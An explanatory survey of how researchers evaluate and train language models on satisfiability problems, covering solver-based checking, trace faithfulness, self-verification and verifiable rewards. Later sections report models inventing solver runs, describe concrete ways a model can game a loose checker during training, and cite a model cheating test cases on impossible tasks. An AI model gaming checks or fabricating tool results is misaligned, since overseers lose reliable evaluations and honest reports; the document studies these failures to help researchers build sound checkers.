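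The researcher can also test this exactly by asking the model to list the conflicting conditions, then running MiniSAT on only the corresponding clauses. If the result is "unsatisfiable" and the list is minimal or at least short, the model has found a real conflict, whichever core it used.

### Search in DeepSeek-R1's traces

Hazra and colleagues read the models' reasoning traces themselves. They mostly presented their formulas of up to 10 variables as a menu puzzle. Each clause became one person's likes and dislikes, and the model had to choose dishes so that every person got something they liked or avoided something they disliked. If no choice worked, the model had to return two empty lists.

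GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well on easy formulas, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the threshold. Many formulas there are unsatisfiable, so a program that always returned an empty list, meaning "unsatisfiable", would probably have done better.

DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate on hard formulas near the threshold than the other models were on easy ones. Its accuracy was also about the same whether a formula had few or many solutions, which suggests that it searched more systematically than the other models did.

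R1's traces looked like a search too. The model checked for clauses with one literal, looked for variables that appeared with only one sign, tried values, followed their consequences, and backtracked after a conflict. GPT-4o made one choice after another without going back. But R1 also made mistakes that no correct solver would make:

- It overlooked clauses, for example by considering only 47 out of 48.
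- After backtracking, it sometimes treated a variable as though it still had its old value.
- It often stopped before it had tried every branch.

In one example, R1 tried several branches of a satisfiable formula, found a contradiction in each, and answered "unsatisfiable" before exploring the whole search tree. On an unsatisfiable formula, the same incomplete search would have given the right label, and a test that scores only labels would have marked the answer correct even though R1 stopped early.

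These observations come from a selection of traces that the researchers annotated by hand, so they don't show how common each mistake was. R1's search was less orderly on the menu puzzles than on plain formulas, although the underlying problem was the same.

Asking a model to describe its own search is less informative. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to report how many choices it had made and how often it had backtracked. The numbers stayed low or fluctuated, and didn't peak near the threshold as MiniSAT's did. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a pronounced increase, and its labels didn't follow MiniSAT's pattern either.

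A model might use a different search method from MiniSAT, so its true counts needn't match MiniSAT's. But the prompt asked for the numbers without any explanation, and a model can make them up. Zhang and colleagues left the reported counts out of their later analysis for this reason. Trace length is a better measure of effort because researchers can count the tokens directly. Hazra and colleagues found that R1 wrote more on formulas near the threshold.

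### Testing a single step with a solver

A solver can check individual steps in a trace as well as the final answer. One such step might be the inference that the choices made so far force a literal ℓ to be true. This inference is correct exactly when the formula, the choices and ¬ℓ are jointly unsatisfiable, meaning that no solution agrees with the choices and makes ℓ false.

Take this satisfiable formula from the section on checking assignments:

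(x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₂ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄)

A model outputs the step "x₁ is true and x₂ is false, so x₃ must be false." To test this, the researcher runs MiniSAT with x₁ true, x₂ false and x₃ *true*. The second clause then requires x₄ to be true, and the third requires it to be false. MiniSAT returns "unsatisfiable", so the step is valid.

If the model had written "x₁ is true, so x₄ must be true," the researcher would run MiniSAT with x₁ true and x₄ false. All four clauses hold if x₂ is also true, so MiniSAT would return "satisfiable" with an assignment that is a counterexample to the step.

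This test can't distinguish good steps from bad ones when the formula is unsatisfiable. Adding ¬ℓ to an unsatisfiable formula leaves it unsatisfiable, so every step passes, including both "x₃ must be true" and "x₃ must be false". The same happens with a satisfiable formula after a model has made choices that can't all hold. The researcher should first run the solver on the formula and the choices without ¬ℓ. If the result is already "unsatisfiable", the researcher should be suspicious of any step the test marks as "valid".

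A researcher can check a trace about an unsatisfiable formula by giving the solver only the clauses cited in each step, one step at a time. The unsound argument at the start of this section cites (x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ ¬x₄) and (x₄). MiniSAT finds these two clauses satisfiable together, so they don't contradict each other and the step fails. This check requires the model to name the clauses it uses, which the researcher can request in the prompt.

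A weaker test accepts any step that is consistent with what came before. *SymStep* (2026) describes such a verifier for puzzles about matching people with attributes, and warns that a made-up claim can pass if it doesn't contradict earlier ones. In the four-clause example, "x₁ is true, so x₄ must be true" would pass, because the formula has a solution with both variables true. Only the test with ¬x₄ shows that x₄ could also be false.

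*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies step-by-step checking to ordinary English. A language model splits each step into premises, background assumptions and a conclusion, and translates them into logic. A solver then tests whether the premises and assumptions are inconsistent with the negated conclusion. The system also checks that the premises and assumptions are consistent with one another.

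Without any correction from the system, Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of questions correctly on ProntoQA, a benchmark of simple deductions, but 64% of its steps failed verification. GPT-5-nano answered every question correctly on the same benchmark, and only 11% of its steps failed. A sound step may also fail because the translation is wrong or the solver can't decide. This probably explains many of Gemini's failures, since it answered nearly every question correctly. A plain CNF formula needs no translation, so step-by-step results on satisfiability problems should be easier to interpret.

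### Why a valid trace may still be unfaithful

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A trace can pass every logical test and still be unfaithful. For example, a model could guess a planted solution from the signs of the literals and then write a valid derivation that leads to it. A solver would accept every step because it checks only whether the steps are correct, not whether the model used them to reach the answer.

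Sourav and Balwani cite earlier studies in which models left out factors that had influenced their answers, or gave plausible reasons for conclusions they had reached in some other way. A researcher can test for this by editing the trace, for example by changing a value halfway through and letting the model continue. If the final assignment stays the same when the altered trace should lead to a different one, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the text.

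Experiments with small models show that a trace and an answer can be only loosely connected. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial arithmetic word problems. A program could check each line of a trace, including whether the line used the right quantities. The training traces were all valid and covered problems with up to 15 operations.

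On problems of familiar length, nearly all answers were right and their traces were nearly always valid. On problems with 23 operations, accuracy fell to 58.0%, and 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, an error a casual reader could easily miss.

The researchers then trained other models on damaged traces. One was trained on problems paired with traces from other problems. It never produced a valid trace, yet it answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly. Another was trained on traces with a tenth of the words in each sentence out of order, and it was about as accurate as the original model even on long problems. A trace can therefore help a model reach an answer without being a valid derivation of it.

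The model with traces from other problems did well mainly on short problems. On problems with 15 operations, it scored only 20%, compared with 98.8% for the model with proper traces and about 15% for always answering zero. A relevant trace seems to matter much more when a problem needs many steps, as large satisfiability problems usually do.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found a similar gap between correct answers and valid reasoning with mazes. They trained models with 500 million parameters to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm, called a trace, before giving a path. The models often found a correct path after an invalid trace. Models trained on traces swapped in from unrelated mazes did about as well, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths, raised accuracy without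 making the traces more valid.

*Position* (2025), which draws on the same maze experiments, argues that researchers should stop describing these traces as "thinking". The evidence doesn't settle the matter for large models, because the small models in the experiments learned a single task from scratch, mostly by imitating fixed traces, while large models learn from much more varied text and tasks. A model may also do useful reasoning internally even when its trace is invalid, as Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge. The experiments do show that a correct answer doesn't establish that the trace is valid, let alone faithful.

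### Missing reasoning, or limits of length and tools

Researchers also disagree about what wrong answers show. In an early study, *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo and five other models on about 6,000 formulas. GPT-4 Turbo solved only about 10% of the search problems near the threshold. The researchers concluded that language models can't truly reason and rely on statistical clues, such as a long prompt, which suggests that the formula is unsatisfiable.

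The same group revised this view a year later, after testing R1. They wrote that R1 "shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning", although its search was still incomplete and sometimes wrong. The 2024 view was therefore too broad, but it may have been right about some older models.

Comparing formulas of similar size gives some evidence that reasoning was missing. GPT-4 Turbo did worse on formulas near the threshold than on longer ones with more clauses per variable, so prompt length alone can't explain its failures. Its better performance on the longer formulas doesn't prove that it reasoned about them, since it could have guessed "unsatisfiable" from the number of clauses.

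Other evidence comes from changes to a problem that leave its logic intact. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that shuffling the clauses significantly changed models' accuracy in every family of 2-SAT formulas they tested. Shuffling improved accuracy in one family, where related clauses had been next to each other. Replacing the fixed sentence templates with short narrative paragraphs lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points. When the second half of a problem was a copy of the first with different names, models rarely detected the repetition, and their accuracy was about the same as on problems without it. A model that reliably extracted the clauses and reasoned about them should be much less sensitive to such changes.

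The opposing explanation is that a model may have learned a suitable method but fail to carry it out over hundreds of steps. Even a low error rate per step would then make most long answers wrong.

One of Es-sebbani and colleagues' families makes this explanation plausible. It is the family with a group of plain clauses and a group of negated ones, linked by a single "bridge" clause of the form (¬p ∨ q). Here p belongs to the plain group and q to the negated group. Every formula of this type has an easy solution: make all variables in the plain group true and all those in the negated group false, then switch p to false. The method is the same at any size, but GPT-OSS-120B's success rate fell steadily as the formulas grew:

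| Clauses | Right label | Valid assignment | Expected with a 0.6% error rate per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 100% | 83% | 74% |
| 100 | 100% | 53% | 55% |
| 200 | 73% | 23% | 30% |

The last column is a rough calculation, which assumes that the model gets each value wrong independently with probability 0.6% and that any wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. These formulas have about as many variables as clauses. The match is close enough that small slips could explain most of the decline, but there may be other causes, because the model may not have used the easy method and some replies were too long to finish.

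Theory also suggests that size is a large part of the problem. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* proves that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can decide 3-SAT up to a chosen size by writing out a search with backtracking. A transformer whose weights the researchers set directly solved every test case. One trained on examples of the search handled new kinds of formulas at familiar sizes but was unreliable on larger ones. So training may not teach a version of the method that works at every size, even though the architecture can represent the method.

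Timeouts are another practical limit, as with GPT-5's unfinished runs on larger formulas. R1's early stopping is harder to explain by a timeout, because R1 gave a definite answer before trying every branch.

Sourav and Balwani's results suggest that a model may also choose the wrong method when it could use a better one. They sorted the sentences in each trace by function, such as trying an assignment, checking a clause or looking for a contradiction. Traces that wrongly ended in "satisfiable" contained more checking of assignments and less searching for contradictions than traces that correctly ended in "unsatisfiable".

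The prompt that raised Llama3-70B's accuracy told it to split into cases and look for contradictions. With this prompt, the model corrected 44 of its 52 wrong "satisfiable" answers, compared with only 6 when it was asked in general terms to try more carefully. The model could apparently follow the better method at least well enough to change its answers. However, the detailed prompt was also longer, and the researchers used the solver's labels to choose which formulas to repeat, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have corrected itself unaided.

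Access to tools changes the result even more. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo reached nearly 100% at every clause ratio when it only had to translate the menu puzzle into a formula for MiniSAT to solve. This makes the earlier failures much less important to someone who wants the right answer, but it shows only that the model understood the puzzle well enough to translate it, not that it can search for a solution itself.

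Checking each step could help separate these explanations. A researcher could use MiniSAT to measure how often a model's steps are invalid, then repeat this on larger formulas. If the error rate per step stays constant while the number of correct answers falls, length is probably the main problem. If steps are often invalid even on small formulas, the model lacks a reliable method. If nearly every step is valid but the model stops with branches untried, it can make the deductions but doesn't organise them into a complete search.

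## Self-checking, external checkers in a loop, and training

Because checking an assignment is much easier than finding one, a model that can't find a satisfying assignment might still recognise one. If so, it could propose answers and reject the bad ones until one passes, without outside help.

### GPT-4 as its own critic

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this idea on GPT-4 with three kinds of problem that a simple program can check: Game of 24, graph colouring and planning. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. In the planning problems, the model must find a sequence of moves that stacks blocks in a given order. A "mystery" version disguises the same problem with unfamiliar names.

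With 100 problems of each kind, they compared four procedures:

- GPT-4 answers once.
- GPT-4 answers, then judges its answer in a separate prompt. If it rejects the answer, it tries again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in view, for up to 15 rounds.
- The loop is the same, but an exact program does the judging. It reports either just that the answer is wrong or also the first error.
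- GPT-4 gets the original question repeatedly, with no record of earlier attempts, until the exact program accepts an answer.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved:

| Problem | One answer | Self-critique | Exact checker: "wrong" only | Exact checker: first error | Resampling, 15 tries | Resampling, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
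| Block stacking | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Block stacking, disguised | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique helped only in ordinary block stacking. In a separate test of its judgement on graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers, so the loop usually discarded a right answer and ended on a later, wrong one. Its verdicts in that test were right 72.4% of the time, but a program that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%, because 382 of the 500 colourings were wrong. In its written criticisms, GPT-4 also mentioned edges that weren't in the graph.

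Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having many guesses and an exact checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little. Three of the four rows fit this conclusion. In ordinary block stacking, however, naming the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

### Later measurements of self-checking

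GPT-4 wrote much shorter reasoning than current models do, so these results might not apply to current models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, both as solvers and as judges of proposed answers, on nine tasks including 3-SAT and Sudoku. It measures a judge's benefit by "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct.

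The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from a different model family. The strongest reasoning models, from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, gained almost nothing from self-checking. One likely reason is that they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it resembled what they would have written.

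Models judged answers well relative to how well they solved problems on 3-SAT and Sudoku, among other tasks. But the 3-SAT formulas had only two to eight clauses, and all were satisfiable. A random assignment satisfies all five clauses of a five-clause formula about half the time, so results on these formulas are weak evidence of how well a model would handle 320 clauses. If a model misread 1% of true clauses as false, it would wrongly reject about 96% of correct assignments for a formula of that size.

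*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more favourable result in mathematics. Three models judged the steps of their own solutions, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models judged better than that baseline.

Checking answers also seems to be a skill that models can learn partly separately from producing them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training small models to judge answers made them much better at finding errors, including in other models' work, while training them to produce answers barely helped with this.

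### How much resampling helps

Suppose a model gets up to 20 independent tries at a satisfiable problem, in a loop where an exact checker tests each answer. If each try has a 10% chance of finding a satisfying assignment, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the loop succeeds about 88% of the time.

Suppose the exact checker is replaced with a model that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. On each try, the chance of a right answer that passes is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance of a wrong answer that passes is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so half of the answers the model accepts are wrong. The loop nearly always accepts an answer within 20 tries, but it ends with a right answer only 49% of the time.

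More generally, if p is the chance that an answer is right, t the share of right answers that the checker accepts and f the share of wrong ones, then

share of accepted answers that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Extra tries don't increase the share of accepted answers that are right. At p = 0.1 and t = 0.9, the checker would have to accept only about 1% of wrong answers for 90% of the answers it accepts to be right. On harder formulas, where p is 0.01, about eleven in twelve of the answers the original checker accepts would be wrong.

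Asking the model to judge each answer twice would raise the share from 50% to 90% only if its two verdicts were independent. A model that overlooks a clause once may well overlook it again, so a judge from another model family is a better choice, and for satisfiability the dozen-line checker is better than either.

The 88% figure also assumes that the model has the same chance of solving each formula. A model that always solves a tenth of the formulas and never solves the rest also averages 10% per try, but resampling would not improve its results. Hazra and colleagues found that most models did better on formulas with more satisfying assignments, so the chance varies.

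Published results fall between these extremes. GPT-4 coloured 16% of graphs correctly in one try. If tries were independent, at least one of 15 would be correct for 93% of graphs, but the actual figure was 40%. Results on very small formulas are closer to independence. *SATURN* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 36.7% of formulas with five variables and five clauses in one try and 96.2% within ten, compared with the 99% expected if tries were independent.

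### When no answer exists

On an unsatisfiable formula, no assignment passes the check, so the loop runs until something stops it. Stechly and colleagues did not run into this because all their test problems had solutions.

The simplest stopping rule is a limit on the number of tries, but reaching the limit doesn't prove that the formula is unsatisfiable. Suppose half the formulas are satisfiable and the model has a 10% chance of solving a satisfiable formula on each try. After 20 failures, the probability that the formula is satisfiable falls from 50% to 11%. If the chance per try is only 1%, the probability is still 45% after 20 failures.

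Letting the model decide when to give up is also unreliable, because Zhang and colleagues found that models tend to call every formula satisfiable. A researcher can instead ask for a refutation or run a solver first. The solver determines whether the formula is satisfiable, but anyone who only wants that answer then doesn't need the loop.

### Step-by-step feedback on puzzles

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) gave newer models an exact checker for Sudoku and 19 other kinds of grid puzzle. The model can make a move, check the board or start again. The checker returns the broken rule and the squares involved, for example when the same number appears twice in one row.

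At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 solved 20.2% of 84 puzzles in a single reply and 56.0% of the same puzzles with the checker. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved 0.3% of 300 puzzles in a single reply and 30% of a set of 30 with the checker. With extended thinking, it improved only from 28.6% to 33.3% on 84 puzzles. GPT-5.2 with no reasoning solved none of the 30 puzzles even with the checker, so feedback can't replace the ability to propose useful moves.

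Across all models, the median attempt in the loop took 29 turns and 17 minutes, and the longest ran for 14.3 hours. GPT-5.2's attempts at the highest setting cost about $10 each. Waugh compared the loop with single replies but not with resampling at the same cost, so the results don't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the extra computation.

### What a score with tools measures

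A model that can call a solver doesn't have to do the search itself. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, achieved near-perfect results with MiniSAT. When the formula is already in DIMACS format, a test with tools measures little more than whether the model can copy it and knows which program to run. If the problem is stated in words, the test also measures whether the model can translate it into a formula.

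Pati, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MathConstraint*, measured the difference on 329 problems in words, such as scheduling golfers into groups or building graphs with certain properties. Twelve models answered with and without a Python environment that included solvers. Some of the results, in percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 |
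| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 18.5 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 |

The average gain was 28 percentage points for the six leading models and about 20 for all twelve. Pati and colleagues describe the extra skill as translating informal constraints into executable search within a limited number of tool calls. The ranking changes because the test now measures this skill too.

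Claude 4.6 Sonnet ran without extended thinking. Without tools, it gave the right label for 72% of the problems, but it often claimed that a solution existed and then gave an invalid one. Its score was therefore lower than the 30.7% that a program would get by always answering "unsatisfiable". With tools, it found valid solutions far more often. Most of its code used brute-force search, which is enough for small problems, rather than calling a solver.

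The limit on tool calls also had a large effect. Pati and colleagues gave each model eight rounds without disclosing the limit. When they cut the recorded runs off after four rounds, accuracy fell by up to 37 points. If a model reached the limit without submitting an answer, they extracted one from its last message, which recovered 67 of GPT-5.5's answers. Without this fallback, GPT-5.5 would have scored about 60.5% with tools, lower than its score without tools.

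### Invented solver calls

Zhao and colleagues gave their models no tools, but on hard problems the models sometimes wrote as if they had run a solver. On the hardest core and correction-set problems, o3-mini gave shorter replies, with an invented result or shortcut in place of the work.

In their follow-up on 20 formula pairs, Zhao and colleagues grouped the problems by how many choices a solver had to make. The share of all o3-mini replies that contained a made-up step or rule rose from 10% on the easiest group to 69% on the hardest. For QwQ-32B it rose from 52% to 100%, and for DeepSeek-R1 from 66% to 89%. These figures include both invented solver calls and statements that a clause holds when it doesn't, which may be ordinary misreadings.

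An exact checker rejects a wrong assignment even if the model confidently describes a solver run that never happened. On an unsatisfiable formula, however, a model that invents a solver run may still give the right label by chance. If the model has tools, the researcher should compare any solver result it claims with the log of programs that actually ran.

### The checker as a training reward

A checker can also train a model. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training program adjusts the model to make the rewarded answers more likely.

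The method that both Zhao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used, GRPO, compares each answer with others to the same problem. An answer's "advantage" is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of 16 assignments are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so correct assignments get an advantage of about +1.73 and wrong ones about −0.58. If all 16 fail or all succeed, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that formula. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a formula on each try, at least one of 16 tries succeeds 81% of the time, but at 1% this falls to 15%. Training formulas must therefore produce a mix of successes and failures, which a researcher can arrange by choosing the formulas' size.

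Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 pairs of formulas with 3 to 8 variables. A correct answer earned 1 point, and following the requested layout earned up to 0.1 more. They trained one copy to find assignments for formulas in logical notation, a second to find assignments for the cookie stories, and a third to solve MaxSAT problems. The copies trained on logical notation also improved on the evaluation set, which includes larger formulas.

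They repeated the experiment with a model twice the size. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, averaged over eight runs:

| Training | Assignments, notation | Assignments, story | MaxSAT, notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 4.4 | 12.9 |
| Assignments, notation | 70.8 | 0.6 | 17.1 |
| Assignments, story | 12.0 | 11.3 | 14.2 |
| MaxSAT, notation | 41.5 | 1.3 | 46.3 |
| Assignments, both wordings | 64.4 | 10.5 | 22.0 |

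Training on notation raised accuracy on notation more than fivefold but reduced accuracy on the stories almost to zero. Both versions express the same formulas, so whatever the model learnt was closely tied to the notation. Training on both wordings prevented the loss, but accuracy on the stories reached only 10.5%. Training on MaxSAT helped a great deal with finding assignments, but training on assignments helped much less with MaxSAT.

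Zhao and colleagues also used two outside mathematics tests. The score on one rose from 75.7% to between 77.7% and 79.3%. On the other, a set of competition problems, the changes ranged from −3.3 to +1.7 points, which is within the variation between runs, although the paper reports consistent improvements on both tests.

Liu and colleagues moved the model to harder formulas during training once it solved enough of the current ones. On harder formulas that the models hadn't trained on, the chance of solving one within three tries rose from 10.1% to 24.2% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 36.1% to 64.2% for the model with 7 billion. Average scores in mathematics and programming rose by 4.9 and 1.8 points.

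Some of the smaller model's gain may have come from learning to finish and format its answers. Before training, it solved 36.7% of the five-clause formulas, fewer than the 51% or so that random assignments would satisfy. After training, it solved 70.3%. The larger model started well above random guessing, so its improvement is better evidence that it learned a method.

Liu and colleagues trained only on satisfiable formulas, as did Zhao and colleagues when training models to find assignments. This keeps the reward simple, but it never rewards a model for recognising that no assignment exists, and it could strengthen the existing bias towards answering "satisfiable".

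### What answer-only rewards do to the trace

In these experiments, the main reward depends only on the final answer, so a response with clear reasoning gets the same main reward as one with nonsensical reasoning if both end in the same valid assignment.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, found that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder for people to follow. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate than they had been with solutions from the model before this training.

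To address this, they trained a much smaller model as a checker. The large model had to write correct solutions that the small one accepted and, in other runs, wrong solutions that it also accepted. The researchers then used the wrong solutions to train a better checker. By the end, people could judge the large model's solutions from the first kind of run about as well as those it wrote before training. In those runs, the large model became more accurate than it was at the start but remained less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

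An unreadable trace matters most when the model answers "unsatisfiable", because the trace may be the only evidence for that answer. Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating a model's reasoning from its proof that the answer is correct. A refutation would do this, since the reasoning could take any form as long as the refutation passed the check.

Training can also reward the evidence that supports an answer. *Sequent-Prover* describes models that write logical constraints, run the solver Z3 on them and revise them before answering. The training examples had to contain a correct answer and at least one working, non-trivial program that used the information in the problem. Correct answers with weak support served as examples of what to avoid. For the smallest model, accuracy per attempt rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of problems it solved in all four attempts rose from 64.1% to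 91.7%. These filters can reject an empty program but may miss one that mistranslates the problem.

### Exploiting a loose checker

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a fixed checking program avoids the errors of a learned judge, but a model may still find incorrect answers that pass. A minor bug in the checker affects a few scores in an evaluation. It matters more in training, because the model writes huge numbers of answers and anything that earns a reward becomes more common.

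A checker might read signed numbers into a list and accept the answer if every clause has at least one literal in the list. This works on ordinary answers, but the checker also accepts "1 −1 2 −2 3 −3 4 −4" for every formula with four variables, including unsatisfiable ones, because the list contains every possible literal. Rejecting answers that give a variable contradictory values prevents this.

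Other mistakes are just as easy to exploit. If the parser accepts a reply when any assignment in it works, the model can pass a five-variable problem by listing all 32 assignments. If the checker tests whether removing a correction set makes the formula satisfiable, but not whether the set is minimal, the model can pass by removing every clause.

Defaulting missing variables to false is a milder problem. A blank answer then passes only if setting every variable to false satisfies the formula, which is rare with many random clauses but happens about half the time with five.

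*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes that partial credit gives the model something to learn from when every answer fails a strict test, but can reward incomplete answers. The share of clauses satisfied would be a poor reward, just as it is a poor score, because random guesses do well on it. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) used a reward with several stages to train a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. By the end, the average reward was 0.752 on training problems but had fallen to 0.539 on validation problems. These averages don't show how many programs fully passed, so the researchers also inspected the outputs for strategies that exploited the stages.

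A checker can also be too strict. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) audited 30 automatic checkers and found that many rejected good answers. Some models avoided the letter "j" as instructed, then failed because they added a note saying they had avoided "j". Of 189 logic puzzles, 106 had more than one solution, but the checker accepted only one for each. Training against such a checker would discourage correct answers.

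Researchers can look for both faults before training starts. They can give the checker every satisfying assignment of some small formulas, all of which it should accept, and then mix unsatisfiable formulas into the training set. If the checker ever rewards an assignment for one of those, it has a bug.

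## Is checking easier than producing outside satisfiability?

A checker makes a good training reward for satisfiability because it can instantly check an assignment that took a long search to find. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) calls this gap the asymmetry of verification. Wei finds it in many other tasks and expects AI to become much better at tasks that have it than at those that don't.

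### Jason Wei's examples and his law

Sudoku is the standard example of a problem that is easier to check than to solve. A solver has to try many numbers against the constraints, but anyone can check a finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes. Similarly, a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but an ordinary user can quickly see whether it works.

For some tasks, checking an answer takes about as much work as producing it. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about 900 column additions, and checking the sum takes about as many. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but testing whether it is good for people would take years.

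Preparation can make checking even easier relative to producing an answer. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases makes code nearly as easy to check. *Rethinking verifiability* separates problems that can be checked directly from those that need privileged information such as an answer key. In satisfiability, an assignment can be checked directly, but a bare answer of "unsatisfiable" has to be compared with the solver's label, which serves as the key. Someone has to solve a problem to make its key, so answer keys don't help with unsolved problems.

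Jason Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Ideally, everyone agrees on what counts as a good solution, checks are fast, many can run at once, the results have little noise, and the score is graded rather than pass or fail. Checking whether an assignment satisfies a formula meets all these conditions except the last.

As evidence, he points out that AI has so far solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of them are easy to verify. But he also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks tend not to become popular, so there are few of them for comparison.

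The law also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. A proposed satisfying assignment is quick to check, but if P ≠ NP, no fast method works on every formula, so the prediction depends heavily on what counts as "possible to solve".

### Wentworth's halting example

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from thinking about problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops. A single line that prints "hello" is enough, but no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

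Suppose a program H could always correctly decide whether a given program halts. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". Either way, H is wrong about D, so H can't exist.

This result concerns a single method that has to work for all inputs. Many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, a program with no loops or recursive calls always halts. In the discussion under the post, Wentworth said that the difficulty comes from having to cover every input, and that it matters most when an adversary chooses the input. A checker may be reliable on ordinary programs and still fail on one designed to fool it.

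Training can create this pressure even if nobody intends to deceive. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that training an AI system on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of arithmetic slips but only 10% of false assumptions, and a model starts out making both equally often. If training removes only the errors that reviewers catch, 90% of the remaining errors will be false assumptions.

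Models can also try to cheat test cases. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 did so 45% of the time when a coding task was impossible.

### The replies

One commenter answered that a buyer doesn't have to judge every possible submission. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, they can ask for a taller one. Likewise, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program whose behaviour is unclear. This works if clear examples are easy to produce, though it also rejects some good work.

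Wentworth replied that an adversary would look for a program that seems clear but isn't. He also argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

The commenter next suggested having another AI system look for flaws, since confirming a flaw is usually much easier than finding it. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, using bugs in a large code base as the example.

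The history of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, supports both sides. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a map on which Kempe's method of recolouring failed. Readers could confirm the failure by following the steps on that map, but finding such a map had taken eleven years.

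Another commenter asked how bug reports could establish that no bugs remain. Satisfiability has the same problem, since failing to find a satisfying assignment doesn't prove that none exists.

Wentworth also doubted that people would notice if flaws were often hard to confirm, because they would usually miss those flaws. The first commenter proposed looking for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and noted that in software an attacker can settle whether a flaw is real by carrying out the attack. The commenter looked at some results from a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This is some evidence that flaws are easy to confirm, but not that they are easy to find.

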